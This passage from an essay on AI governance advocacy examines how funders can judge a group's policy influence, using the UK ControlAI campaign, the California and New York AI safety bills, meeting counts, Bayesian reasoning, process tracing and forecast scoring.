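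CAIP had avoided asking for a ban because its staff found that the idea drew "blank stares" in Congress and quickly ended meetings. British lawmakers were willing to endorse one. However, a congressional staffer considering a bill faces a very different decision from a backbencher considering a letter, and the British government was no more willing than Congress to legislate for a ban.

### The government's own clause

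By the end of September 2026, ControlAI had influenced many public positions but no policy. Then, on 12 October, the government announced that it would explore strengthening the same bill against new AI risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) includes loss of control over AI systems that "evade human oversight" among those risks.

A week later the government proposed an amendment of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as helping the government understand AI security incidents and prevent them from recurring. In a critical comment piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes much broader powers that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that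 refused. The details were to follow in later regulations, so both descriptions may be fair.

By 24 November the bill was back in the Commons for MPs to consider the Lords' changes. Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026) records one of that day's votes, in which Labour MPs cast 275 of the 278 votes that defeated a Conservative-backed amendment. With that many Labour votes, the government's own clause was very likely to survive.

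Whether this counts as lobbying success for ControlAI depends on which of its requests is the measure. In its statement, ControlAI asked for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, and the new clause would go some way towards that. The request in NC12 was for a power to shut systems down, which the government had rejected. The campaign's most ambitious aim is a ban on superintelligence, and the clause falls far short of that. An organisation with modest, medium and radical requests can often match one of them to whatever happens, so a funder should find out in advance which request the grant is for.

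Influence is harder to establish, though some evidence suggests ControlAI had it. Its supporters had spent months pressing for AI powers in this bill, and the government then used the same bill. NC12 and the October announcement both mention AI systems that escape human oversight. The government also promised to work out the details with parliamentarians, some of whom ControlAI had briefed.

But ministers were using this language before ControlAI had much support. García Martínez quotes Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who warned in February 2025 that losing oversight and control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models before the 2024 election, and ControlAI's statement refers to that promise. Britain also had a new prime minister in 2026, and the government was increasingly worried about AI and cyberattacks. Any of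 these could have led to the clause without ControlAI. It would help to know when officials began drafting the clause and whose proposals they had at the time.

### The companies' meetings

While ControlAI was briefing backbenchers, AI companies were meeting ministers. lgonza and their co-author used government transparency records to count at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and others in favour of the technology between October 2024 and December 2025. The technology department held 314 of these, about five a week. ControlAI had roughly one ministerial meeting, and none with that department.

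They also report that industry voices outnumbered others at the department by 8.7 to 1. This doesn't quite match their counts of 314 meetings with industry and 28 with everyone else, which give a ratio of about 11 to 1, but either ratio is very lopsided. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings at the department, more than all charities, universities and campaign groups combined.

People with an interest in ControlAI made this count, but others can check it against the public records. It probably understates total contact with government, because the records leave out special advisers, informal conversations and most civil servants. It is also a poor measure of lobbying against regulation, because many of the meetings may have been about data centres, investment or the government's own use of AI, which ministers would want to discuss with companies anyway.

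Britain passed no binding law on the most powerful AI systems in that period, but the 530 meetings may not be the reason. Britain had no such law before the meetings either, and the government might have delayed its promised rules just as long if the companies had held no meetings.

### Why inaction favours some lobbyists

When AI executives went to the White House in September 2026, Congress had no AI legislation planned. That was the outcome a company opposing a federal safety law wanted, but a failure for an organisation seeking one, even if both had equally good meetings with the same officials.

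Suppose a federal AI bill has a 2.5% chance of becoming law if nobody lobbies on it. An advocacy group that doubles this chance to 5% will still lose 95% of the time. If a company opposing the bill instead halves the chance to 1.25%, it will get its way 98.75% of the time, but it would have won 97.5% of the time without any lobbying. The company's record will look far better than the advocacy group's, although the group changed the odds by twice as many percentage points.

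A funder who compares an advocacy group's record with an industry lobby's will therefore mostly be comparing an attempt to change the status quo with a defense of it. Meta alone spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, 15 times what CAIP needed to keep its whole team for a year, but CAIP's bill would very probably have failed even if Meta had spent nothing.

The advantage belongs to whoever defends the existing policy, not to companies as such. In 2025 several technology companies and investors wanted Congress to pass a multiyear ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, so they were the ones who needed a change. They had plenty of access and a sympathetic administration, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a large budget bill.

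AI companies also disagree with one another, and one company may oppose a strict bill but support a mild one. Companies can therefore use "industry" meetings to ask for a law or to try to block it, and a count of the meetings doesn't show how many were for each purpose.

### Three state bills

The most important American laws on the safety of advanced AI have come from states. CAIP had chosen to focus on Congress because the federal government could override state laws. The 2025 attempt to override them shows that the worry was reasonable. But the base rates for passing legislation were better in the states well before any of these bills passed.

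California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over severe harms. Advocacy groups worried about AI risks officially sponsored the bill, so they had about as much access to Wiener as an outside organisation can get. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress opposed it. Both chambers passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

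Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them in risky settings. He also asked academic experts to advise on what the state should do instead. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended more openness from developers, incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

Wiener put these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It has no liability rules like those in SB 1047.

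New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original text would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after the legislature's leaders agreed to changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

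| Visible before the governor decided | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author belonged to the majority party | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Passed both chambers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI companies and investors | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed; Anthropic cautiously favourable | Anthropic endorsed; some trade groups opposed | Some investors and trade groups opposed |
| Governor's position | Public doubts in the last two weeks | Own expert group had recommended similar measures | Sought major changes |
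| Outcome | Vetoed | Signed | Signed after major changes |

The first two signs are among the best predictors of whether a bill will advance, but they don't distinguish the vetoed bill from the other two. Once all three had passed their legislatures, the outcome depended on the governor, whose own position was the most useful remaining sign. This fits the evidence from the 98 federal issues, where the administration's opposition made change much less likely.

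Newsom usually vetoes about one in seven of the bills that reach him. At the start of September 2024, a forecaster who relied on this rate alone would have given SB 1047 about an 85% chance of being signed. The heavy opposition was a reason to go lower, but Newsom's doubts became public only in the middle of the month, when advocates had very little time left to respond.

The sponsors' record also changed with time. In October 2024 a funder would have seen a failed bill. A year later, the same work looked like the first stage of a success, because the veto had led to the expert group and the expert group had led to SB 53. SB 1047 quite plausibly caused this chain of events. But California might have passed a transparency law in 2025 anyway, and the opposition might have been less organised without the fight over SB 1047.

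### Explanations that come after the outcome

Three bills are too few to show why SB 1047 was vetoed. It was the strictest, the first, and the only one that a governor decided on during a presidential election campaign, and it had the most prominent opponents. Any of these differences could be the reason.

People can interpret the same event in opposite ways depending on what happens later. Now that SB 53 is law, Newsom's earlier veto of SB 1047 looks like useful groundwork. If he had vetoed SB 53 as well, many people would have called the first veto an obvious warning that he would never sign an AI safety bill. Strong opposition from technology investors doesn't seem enough to explain why SB 1047 failed, because the RAISE Act faced it too and became law.

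The choice of cases adds to the problem, because these bills are famous for having reached a governor's desk. Hundreds of other AI bills had majority-party authors and keen supporters but died in committee, and nobody writes their histories. Some of those campaigns were probably as persistent and willing to compromise as the ones for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A funder who studied only those two bills would miss this and conclude that persistence and a willingness to compromise lead to laws.

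Forecasts written before the outcome are much harder to distort in this way, and there is still time to make some for the British campaign. Anyone who thinks ControlAI's signatures will lead to a ban on superintelligence, or to a power to shut down dangerous AI systems, can record a probability and a date.

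## What a meeting count tells a funder

Funders usually have to decide on a grant before anyone can check such a forecast. CAIP's donors, for example, had to judge it by other signs after only two years.

### What four funders look for

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, lists six considerations: the applicant's theory of change (its account of how the work would reduce catastrophic risk), track record, strategic judgement, awareness of risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, weighs these "holistically" and gives none of them a number. A first grant is typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and renewal depends on how the project has gone. Most applicants who fail at the first stage get no feedback.

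Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* uses five of the same criteria. Longview, which advises large donors, adds that proposals should not "merely aim to marginally advance the literature or have meetings". None of the four funders comes much closer than this to publishing a view on access metrics.

Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* lists questions it asks about grants in general, such as what would happen without the grant, how competent the key people are and why the grant might fail. At least two staff members must consider the opportunity exceptional. Staff then send donors a report that includes the best case against the grant and numerical predictions of its effects. At later check-ins, they compare the results with what they expected.

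The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve evaluators estimated how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation. Tallinn made similar estimates of how far to trust each evaluator, and software combined these estimates to recommend $34.33 million in grants.

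Each number in this process records somebody's judgement. Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, got a recommendation of $504,000 from the three evaluators on one track and $12,000 from the six on another, although the two tracks recommended similar totals overall. The Survival and Flourishing Fund accepts such disagreement. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the system favours grants that at least one evaluator is excited about. The evaluators also change each round, and in 2026 the fund required them only to skim every eligible application. An applicant therefore cannot know whether the next evaluators will care about its meetings.

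Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs who have promised to give money away. In *Our approach to charity*, it lists track record, team strength and evidence of cost-effectiveness among its criteria, but it treats policy advocacy as "hits-based" giving, where a few large successes can make up for many failures.

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totaling about $1.2 million. One grant, of $100,000, went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that had worked directly with senior officials for several years. It paid for polling and communications to defend Britain's AI safety institutions while political support for them was weak, rather than for more meetings with officials.

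Published criteria show what funders intend to weigh, but a long list of meetings might still sway them when they assess a track record. None of the four funders tells applicants how many meetings would be enough.

### A proposal for written scores

CAIP's executive director considered this a serious failing. The director had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. Applicants knew in advance how they would be scored. A housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. In 2025, after several AI funders had turned CAIP down, the director argued that they should do something similar.

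Under this proposal, funders would publish their criteria, give each one a weight and score every applicant on it. For advocacy groups, the director suggested starting with the number of meetings with politicians, events that many politicians attend, favourable mentions in the press, endorsements quoted in congressional press releases, and edits to bills, weighted by importance. A funder could overrule the total but would have to write down why. The director thought this would limit bias, since AI safety funders employ far more people with a background in research than in advocacy, and these staff may prefer researchers without noticing.

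The director had an obvious stake in the matter, but parts of the argument are strong. CAIP's rejections contained no scores, and one cited doubts about its "political aptitudes" without explaining what those were. Nobody had told CAIP how many meetings or edits $2 million should buy. Written criteria would have helped it plan, or decline the money, and would have let outsiders criticise the weight given to each one.

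The case for scoring meetings is weaker. A funder that houses homeless people wants the apartment itself, but a meeting is at best a step towards the policy change an AI governance funder wants. The director also acknowledged that AI governance funders get little feedback about which grants worked. Scoring would make their decisions more consistent, but without that feedback nobody could tell whether the system gave meetings too many points.

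Some grantmakers doubt that numbers can be used to evaluate grants at all. One had suggested comparing projects by how many "micro-dooms" they avert, each being a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe, but later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that funders mostly had to rely on their best guesses. The director replied that even a rough estimate could show which of two grants was ten times better. That is a good reason to estimate a grant's effects, which counting meetings does not do.

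### Crowding out, backfire and leadership

Funders also worry that a weak advocate may do harm. CAIP's director estimated that an average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If that is right, one half-hour meeting with a weak advocate could use up all the time a staffer has for AI that year. A weak advocate's high meeting count would then partly measure the time it had taken from better advocates.

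A former CAIP staff member thinks that contact is more likely to increase interest in AI safety. Representative Bill Foster came to a CAIP demonstration of AI risks and has since attended other AI safety events. This is weak evidence, because Foster was already interested enough to come to the demonstration. Both views could be right about different offices, since an interested office may want to hear from several groups, while an indifferent one may take a single meeting out of politeness and consider the subject closed.

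Advocacy can also backfire by turning an issue into a partisan fight or by getting a bad rule into law, where it may stay for decades. Fifty meetings that convinced Republican offices that AI safety is a Democratic cause would look the same in a grant report as fifty useful ones. A failed campaign can make the next one harder, whereas a failed research project mostly wastes money. Longview Philanthropy asks applicants to consider how others could politicise or misuse their work.

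Defenders of advocacy reply that AI is becoming a political issue anyway, so the question is whether careful safety advocates will be part of the debate. This seems right, but it only supports funding careful advocates. Funders can't sit in on the meetings and have to trust the people who do, so they put a lot of weight on leadership.

A funder can learn little about an organization's leadership from a meeting count. CAIP's former staff member concedes that CAIP hired too quickly and that two members of the founding team left early over differences about its direction, and wouldn't blame a funder for holding this against it. Neither the hiring problem nor the reason for the departures would appear in a meeting log. Still, leadership is the criterion on which a funder can most easily mistake familiarity for quality, so a written definition would help more here than for most criteria.

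### The case for counting meetings

Meeting counts do have advantages. They are available within months, whereas a federal AI bill will probably never pass. They cost almost nothing to collect, because the organisation already has a calendar. A funder can also check them by comparing the calendar with public registers, where these exist, or by calling a few of the offices. A claim that "policymakers are taking the issue more seriously" is much harder to check.

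A young organisation may have little to show except its meetings. If it has a one-year grant to brief congressional committees, it is unlikely to have changed a law by the time it applies for renewal. A fair early test of its plan is whether the committees agreed to a first meeting and then to another.

A lack of access can be even more informative. If an organisation's plan depends on briefing officials and none will meet it after a year of trying, the plan is failing, whatever the reason. This doesn't apply to an organisation that works through published research, which officials can use without a meeting.

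### How the count misleads

A meeting count gives the same weight to meetings that are easy to get and meetings that are hard to get. An organisation that has had 200 meetings at OIRA, which reportedly grants every request, may have less standing than one that has had five with Vice-Presidents of the European Commission.

Meetings with allies also tend to make up a disproportionate share of the count. These meetings may still be worthwhile if lobbying works by helping allies, as Hall and Deardorff argue, but then the useful measure is how much extra work the allies did.

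The problem gets worse once grantees know that funders reward meetings. One grantmaker told CAIP's director that groups might arrange hundreds of poor meetings with less relevant staffers. The director answered that funders could also score quality, and that well-designed checklists are hard to cheat. For example, restaurants know that inspectors check for clean floors and dishes, and the easiest way to pass is to clean them. The director thought cheating would seldom be worth the trouble if funders used a five-page scoring guide for a million-dollar grant.

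A meeting held only to raise a count may achieve nothing, whereas a restaurant that cleans only to please the inspector still has clean dishes. Meeting counts are also easy to pad. One employee who met three junior staffers a day could add 300 meetings in 100 working days. Scoring the quality of meetings would help, but somebody would have to judge it, which would bring back much of the informal judgement that the scores were supposed to replace. Even honest organisations would feel pressure to hold more meetings, because a team that spent a week redrafting a clause with one committee lawyer would record fewer than a team that spent the week on introductions.

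Cumulative counts also include meetings with officials who have since left, and those meetings had no detectable link with success in Logeart's EU data. If a quarter of an organisation's contacts leave each year, only about 56% of those it had two years ago are still in place. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* describes funding advocacy that can survive a change of administration. A list of contacts still in office, from more than one party, would be better evidence that an organisation's advocacy can do so than a running total.

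Some of the most valuable contacts may never appear in a count. An office may not want anyone to know that an outside group drafted its amendment. Founders Pledge funds unofficial talks between current, former and likely future officials of rival powers, which publicity could easily end. If a funder ranked grantees by the meetings they could list publicly, a discreet organisation would do worse than one that publicised every meeting. Grantees can tell a funder about some of this work privately, but not when they have promised an official complete secrecy.

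### How far a count should change a funder's mind

Founders Pledge's *Our methodology* lists Bayesian inference among its tools. This is a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It requires a starting probability for a claim and a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The percentages in the following example are invented.

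Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI policy organisations contribute materially to a policy change, meaning the policy would have been noticeably different without them. Before seeing any evidence, a funder should give each organisation a 10% chance of being a contributor. Suppose also that 80% of contributors have a high meeting count, but so do 50% of the others, because meetings are fairly easy to get. The likelihood ratio for a high meeting count is then 80/50, or 1.6.

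Of the 530 organisations with high counts, 80 are contributors. A high count therefore raises the chance that an organisation is a contributor from 10% to about 15%. The funder would still be wrong about six times out of seven if it assumed that organisations with high counts were contributors.

Now suppose that officials have put text from 40% of contributors, but only 4% of the others, into a bill or rule. The likelihood ratio is 10. Of the 76 organisations with accepted text, 40 are contributors, so the chance that an organisation is a contributor rises from 10% to about 53% if it has had text accepted.

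Only 20 of the 470 organisations without a high meeting count are contributors, which lowers the chance that such an organisation is a contributor to about 4%. Among the 924 without accepted text, 60 are contributors, which lowers the chance only to 6.5%. With these numbers, a low meeting count is a better reason for doubt than a lack of accepted text, even though a high count is a much weaker reason for confidence than accepted text is. A funder could reasonably question a grantee because its meeting count is low, but a high count isn't enough reason to reward one.

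The usefulness of a meeting count depends mostly on how many non-contributors also have a high count. The next table keeps the starting chance at 10% and varies the other inputs.

| Evidence (all figures invented) | Share of contributors with it | Share of others with it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being a contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High meeting count | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 15% |
| High count after funders start rewarding it | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 10.5% |
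| High count compared with groups of similar budget | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 23% |
| Repeated meetings requested by senior officials | 50% | 10% | 5 | 36% |
| Accepted text | 40% | 4% | 10 | 53% |
| Accepted text, including trivial edits | 40% | 20% | 2 | 18% |

A meeting count would be stronger evidence if the meetings were hard to get, if officials had asked for them, or if the funder compared organisations with similar budgets. It would be worth almost nothing as evidence if every grantee had learned to produce a high one. Accepted text is hardly better evidence than a meeting count if offices routinely accept small corrections from anyone who offers them.

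No study has measured these percentages for AI policy organisations. The closest real figures come from Logeart's study of comments on EU regulations. A rough calculation from her matched estimates gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 for any recorded meeting as evidence that a comment succeeded. For organisations with 9 to 26 meetings, her estimate implies a ratio of at most about 1.5. These figures measure the success of comments rather than the influence of organisations, but they suggest that a ratio of 1.6 is not too low for meeting counts.

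A higher starting chance raises the final figure but doesn't make the count better evidence. If the funder gives an organisation a 50% chance of being a contributor, a high count raises it to about 62%. If the funder renews grants only when the chance is at least 50%, a high count can change the decision only for organisations that started between about 38% and 50%. Accepted text could change it for any that started between 9% and 50%.

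A funder should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If meetings and accepted text were independent signs, the funder could multiply their two ratios to get 16, and an organisation with both would have a 64% chance of being a contributor. But organisations usually need meetings to get their text accepted. If every organisation with accepted text also had a high meeting count, a funder who knew about the text would learn nothing more from the count, and the chance would stay at 53%.

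Large funders could replace some of the invented percentages with real ones. They have old reports from grantees they renewed and grantees they dropped, and many of these reports presumably mention meetings. The funders would first have to decide which grantees had contributed to a policy change.

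## How to judge an organisation's contribution to a policy change

The statistical studies compare many organisations or bills, but a funder usually has one organisation and one outcome to judge. Advocacy evaluators, who work mostly in health, education and international development, are usually in the same position, and they have several ways to decide whether a grantee contributed to a policy.

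### Process tracing

An evaluator who uses process tracing takes a claim about a single case, such as "our briefings got this clause into the bill", lists the rival explanations, and works out what evidence each would have left. As with the likelihood ratios for meetings and accepted text, evidence is useful if it would probably exist were the claim true, but probably not otherwise.

If the briefings produced the clause, the drafters must have had the organisation's wording before they first drafted the clause. Evaluators call checking this a hoop test. If the wording arrived later, the briefings can't have produced the clause. Earlier arrival is only weak evidence that they did, because other organisations may have sent similar wording that month. "Smoking gun" evidence would hardly ever exist if the claim were false. An example is an email in which the drafter asks to copy a paragraph from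 the organisation's briefing. Drafters seldom write such emails, so not finding one is only weak evidence against the claim.

The Centre for Development Impact's *Applying Process Tracing in Five Steps* (2015) gives an example of smoking-gun evidence from a campaign for free health care in Ghana. The national health insurance authority at first dismissed a report the campaign had published. The authority later changed how it counted active members, and Ghana's delegation told a meeting in Geneva that the report "was very helpful and prompted us to revise our figures". Officials are unlikely to have credited a report they had dismissed unless it had influenced them. Evidence this clear is unusual, and even this example concerns how members were counted, not free health care.

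Beach and Raimondo (2025), in *Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation*, describe a harder case, in which they studied whether a World Bank report had influenced reforms in an unnamed middle-income country. A think tank there had reached similar conclusions, so finding the report's ideas in the government's policy would not show where the government got them. AI policy organisations often face this problem because several of them propose much the same thing. An evaluator can look in the policy for details that only one organisation used, such as an unusual threshold or definition or, better still, a copied mistake.

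Even with good evidence, process tracing cannot measure the size of an effect, as the World Bank's *Process Tracing Method in Program Evaluation* acknowledges, and it takes a lot of time. It also fails if the evaluator investigates the grantee's story thoroughly and the rival explanations only briefly. Aston and Wadeson (2023), in *Process Tracing Innovations in Practice*, prefer structured tests and written scoring guides to formal Bayesian calculations. That seems sensible for most evidence, because a long calculation based on guesses looks more exact than it is.

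### Contribution analysis

In contribution analysis, the evaluator checks each link in the organisation's theory of change. *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (Befani and Mayne, 2014) sets out six steps. The evaluator defines the question, writes down the theory and its assumptions, gathers existing evidence, drafts an account of what the organisation contributed, collects new evidence on the weak points, and revises the account.

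The evaluator can conclude that the organisation contributed if the theory was plausible, the organisation did what it had planned, the expected steps followed, and the evaluator has accounted for other influences. The organisation can be one cause among several, as long as it was an essential part of a set of causes that were together enough to produce the change. This standard suits policy work, because a clause also needs a willing drafter and a chair who will accept it.

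The first three conditions can all hold when the organisation made no difference. Suppose a committee chair decides in January to require incident reports from AI developers. An organisation briefs the chair's staff in March, the staff say the briefing was useful, and the clause appears in April. Every step in the theory happened in the right order. The evaluator can catch the error only by testing the fourth condition and finding out about the January decision. Befani and Mayne recommend adding process-tracing tests, which would make the evaluator look for evidence of an earlier decision.

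### Confidential interviews

Officials may say things in private that they would not say publicly or to the grantee. An interviewer both sides trusted could have called the three offices CAIP did not name, asked whether they had accepted its edits, and kept their names confidential.

Befani and Mayne explain that praise from someone with a stake in a project is weak evidence because that person would probably praise it even if it had failed. An opponent who admits that the organisation beat them is more convincing, though opponents trying to raise money may exaggerate an enemy's power.

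How an interviewer asks also matters. Coffman and Reed, in *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation*, describe interviews with "bellwethers", influential people who follow many policy issues. At least half should have no special connection to the issue being evaluated, and none should know beforehand that the interview is about it. The interviewer first asks which three issues are at the top of the policy agenda. If people mention AI incident reporting unprompted, it has probably reached the agenda, although the organisation may not have put it there.

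Surveys can reach more people, but their answers are hard to interpret. In *Measuring and Understanding Education Advocacy*, Whitehurst, Stuit and colleagues (2015) asked legislators and political insiders in three American states to rate the influence of groups that had lobbied on school bills, and included one group that did not exist. The fictional group averaged 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 7, so a score of 2 is not evidence that a real group had influence.

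The real groups scored clearly higher than the fictional one. But including a fictional group corrects only for guessing, and a well-known organisation that had done nothing on a bill might still outscore an invented one because of its fame. Only 17% to 23% of legislators replied. Respondents also gave opponents of a bill much more credit in the state where it failed than in the states where it passed. Those opponents may have been more effective, or respondents may have inferred their influence from the result.

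Whitehurst and colleagues also asked each group how its tactics had led to the outcome, then checked the steps against official records, press reports and interviews with outsiders. In Tennessee they interviewed groups while the bill was still pending and again after it failed, so the groups could not tailor their whole account to the result. The researchers concluded that this work was too expensive to do regularly.

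### Ratings of policymakers over time

Coffman and Reed also suggest having at least three to five advocates rate each policymaker from 1 to 4 for support and for influence. For support, a policymaker with no known supportive act gets a 1, and a well-known champion gets a 4. Influence depends on things like seniority, party and committee posts. The advocates also rate their confidence in their ratings, which should be lowest when the evidence is something like a staffer saying they "love the issue" in a small meeting. Repeating the ratings each year shows whether support is growing.

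An average rating can hide which policymakers changed their views. Raising 20 ordinary members from 1 to 2 increases the average as much as raising 10 committee chairs from 1 to 3. The ratings can also miss how much an issue matters to a policymaker. A legislator may sincerely support AI safety but give many other issues priority. In *Measuring Political Will*, Stachowiak, Afflerback and Howlett describe political will as a combination of a policymaker's opinion, its intensity and the importance of the issue to them.

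The advocates who give the ratings usually want them to rise, so a funder should also get ratings from people outside the campaign. Even accurate ratings do not show why support grew. Suppose the average rises from 1.8 to 2.4 among policymakers the organisation briefed and from 1.5 to 2.0 among the others. Unless the briefings also influenced the others, they can account for at most about 0.1 of the 0.6-point rise. Even that 0.1 could be because the policymakers who were briefed were already more likely to become supportive.

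### Judging the advocates

All of these methods apply to particular campaigns. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Teles and Schmitt 2011, *Stanford Social Innovation Review*) argues that funders should mostly judge the advocates instead. It compares the American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap on carbon emissions, which both had years of preparation, a lot of money and support from parts of business. Health reform became law in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mostly luck.

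Teles and Schmitt also distrust interim goals, such as a target number of cosponsors, because a small early win can convince politicians that they have dealt with a problem, or alert the other side. They think funders should instead ask whether an organisation notices political changes, understands its opponents and drops tactics that stop working. Funders should also find out whom policymakers and other advocates trust, although rivalry or friendship may bias the answers. Teles and Schmitt want funders to make many different grants, accept that many will fail, and judge them all together over as long a period as possible.

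In Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, a later interview with both of them, Teles says that people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success". The organisation behind a new law may have had a terrible strategy and been lucky.

Holley, Carr and King, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, disagree. They evaluated grants for the Walton Family Foundation, which required each advocacy grantee to state who would achieve what, how much, by when, and how anyone would know. The foundation helped fund a report on how schools evaluate teachers. When the US education secretary cited the report in a speech, the evaluators took this as clear and objective evidence of impact. For a later report, they counted press coverage and downloads.

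Anyone can verify these results, but they are poor evidence of influence. The secretary may have cited the report because it supported what he already wanted to do, and thousands of people can download a report without any policy changing. The foundation's requirement to set goals in advance is more useful than the goals it chose.

*Assessing Advocacy* (Huttner, Blau and Barkhorn, Stanford Social Innovation Review) makes a better objection to relying on judgement. It cites Daniel Kahneman's finding that experts develop reliable intuition when their field is regular enough to predict and they have long practice in learning its patterns. Teles and Schmitt themselves describe politics as chaotic, with causes that are almost impossible to establish. If they are right, a grantmaker could spend 20 years evaluating advocacy without getting much better at it.

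Huttner and colleagues propose scoring nine conditions for success, such as a mobilised public and powerful champions inside government, once with the campaign and once without it. A formula then converts the scores into probabilities. For a campaign to limit oil shale leasing, the estimated chance of success was about one in five without the campaign and about one in two with it, a contribution of about 30 percentage points. People still have to guess the scores, and the article does not test whether campaigns with a 50% forecast succeed about half the time.

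Judging a whole portfolio also takes a long time. Suppose a funder makes 20 grants, and each raises the chance of a different law passing by five percentage points. On average, the grants would lead to one additional law, but there is a 36% chance that they would lead to none. New organisations also cannot wait decades to be judged.

Teles and Schmitt are right that a single win or loss is weak evidence of skill. This is also a reason to write judgements down as probabilities, so that a funder can later check many of them, including those about campaigns that failed.

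### An assessment in six steps

Before the campaign starts, the funder and the organisation should agree on the policy sought, who can adopt or block it, and which weaker versions would count. The policy should be specific enough to check, such as "a clause that requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours" rather than "better AI policy".

They and at least one person who has no stake in the grant should then each record the probability that the clause will enter a bill by a certain date, that it will survive negotiations, and that the bill will become law. Each forecaster does this twice, once assuming that the organisation gets the grant and once assuming that it does not. The difference between the two forecasts is the contribution that the forecaster expects.

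During the campaign, the organisation should log who requested each meeting and what the official did next, such as asking for draft wording or introducing the organisation to a committee lawyer. At the end, the funder should pick meetings from the log at random, since the organisation would pick its best. If 3 of 20 sampled meetings led to some action, the true share among 200 meetings could be between about 3% and 38%, which is a wide range but low enough to rule out a claim that most of the meetings led to something.

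When a policy has a written text, an evaluator should compare every available draft with the final version and with what the organisation submitted. Software that finds shared wording can help, but someone also has to check the dates, what rival organisations submitted, and whether the shared words changed the policy.

The evaluator should then test the rival explanations by interviewing people outside the organisation, including opponents and officials who rejected its advice. The interviews should begin with "Where did this clause come from?" rather than "How much did the organisation help?" Process tracing is expensive, so the evaluator should use it only on the one or two claims that matter most to the renewal decision.

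Finally, the funder should score the forecasts, for example with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower is better. Suppose an organisation gave an 80% chance to a committee hearing, 50% to the clause entering the bill and 25% to the bill becoming law, and only the first two happened. Its score would be (0.2² + 0.5² + 0.25²)/3, or about 0.12. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

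Applicants get the best expected score by forecasting honestly. If a bill has a 25% chance of passing and an applicant says 60% to impress the funder, the applicant's expected score worsens from 0.19 to 0.31. But anyone who gives every federal AI bill a 2.5% chance will also score well, so the funder should check whether forecasters beat the base rate. Three forecasts are far too few to show this, so a funder would need to pool forecasts from many grants.

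A good forecasting score shows that an organisation understands politics, but it doesn't show that the organisation influences policy. Forecasts of what would happen without a grant are harder to score, because once the organisation is funded nobody can observe that outcome. A funder could score these forecasts for rejected applicants that nobody else funded. Without this check, few funders would learn whether they overestimate how much their grants matter.

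### One clause for $1.5 million

Suppose an organisation spends a $1.5 million grant and a committee accepts one of its clauses into a bill. The bill has a 25% chance of becoming law, and the clause had a 60% chance of being included anyway. The organisation therefore added 40 percentage points to the chance that the bill contains the clause. Its expected contribution is 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 enacted clauses, at a cost of $15 million per enacted clause.

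| Change to the example | Expected enacted clauses | Cost per clause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | $15 million |
| Bill has a 2.5% chance, the historical rate for federal AI bills | 0.01 | $150 million |
| Bill has a 50% chance | 0.20 | $7.5 million |
| Clause was 20% likely anyway | 0.20 | $7.5 million |
| Clause was 80% likely anyway | 0.05 | $30 million |
| Clause was 95% likely anyway | 0.0125 | $120 million |
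| Negotiators have a 50% chance of dropping the clause | 0.05 | $30 million |
| Grant cost $750,000 | 0.10 | $7.5 million |

The cost per additional clause adopted rises fastest when the clause was already likely to be adopted. It is four times as high if the chance of adoption without the organisation's work was 95% rather than 80%, yet few people could reliably tell those two probabilities apart. An organisation that pushes a popular clause may therefore have an impressive record even though it contributed very little.

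Process tracing can improve the 60% estimate of the chance that the clause would have appeared anyway. Suppose the evaluator finds a dated email in which a committee lawyer asked the organisation for the wording. If such an email is 60% likely when the organisation made the difference and 20% likely when it did not, the estimate falls to 33% and the cost to $9 million. Suppose the evaluator instead finds that a trade association had sent the same wording a month earlier. If this finding is four times as likely when the clause would have appeared anyway as when it would not, the estimate rises to 86% and the cost to $42 million.

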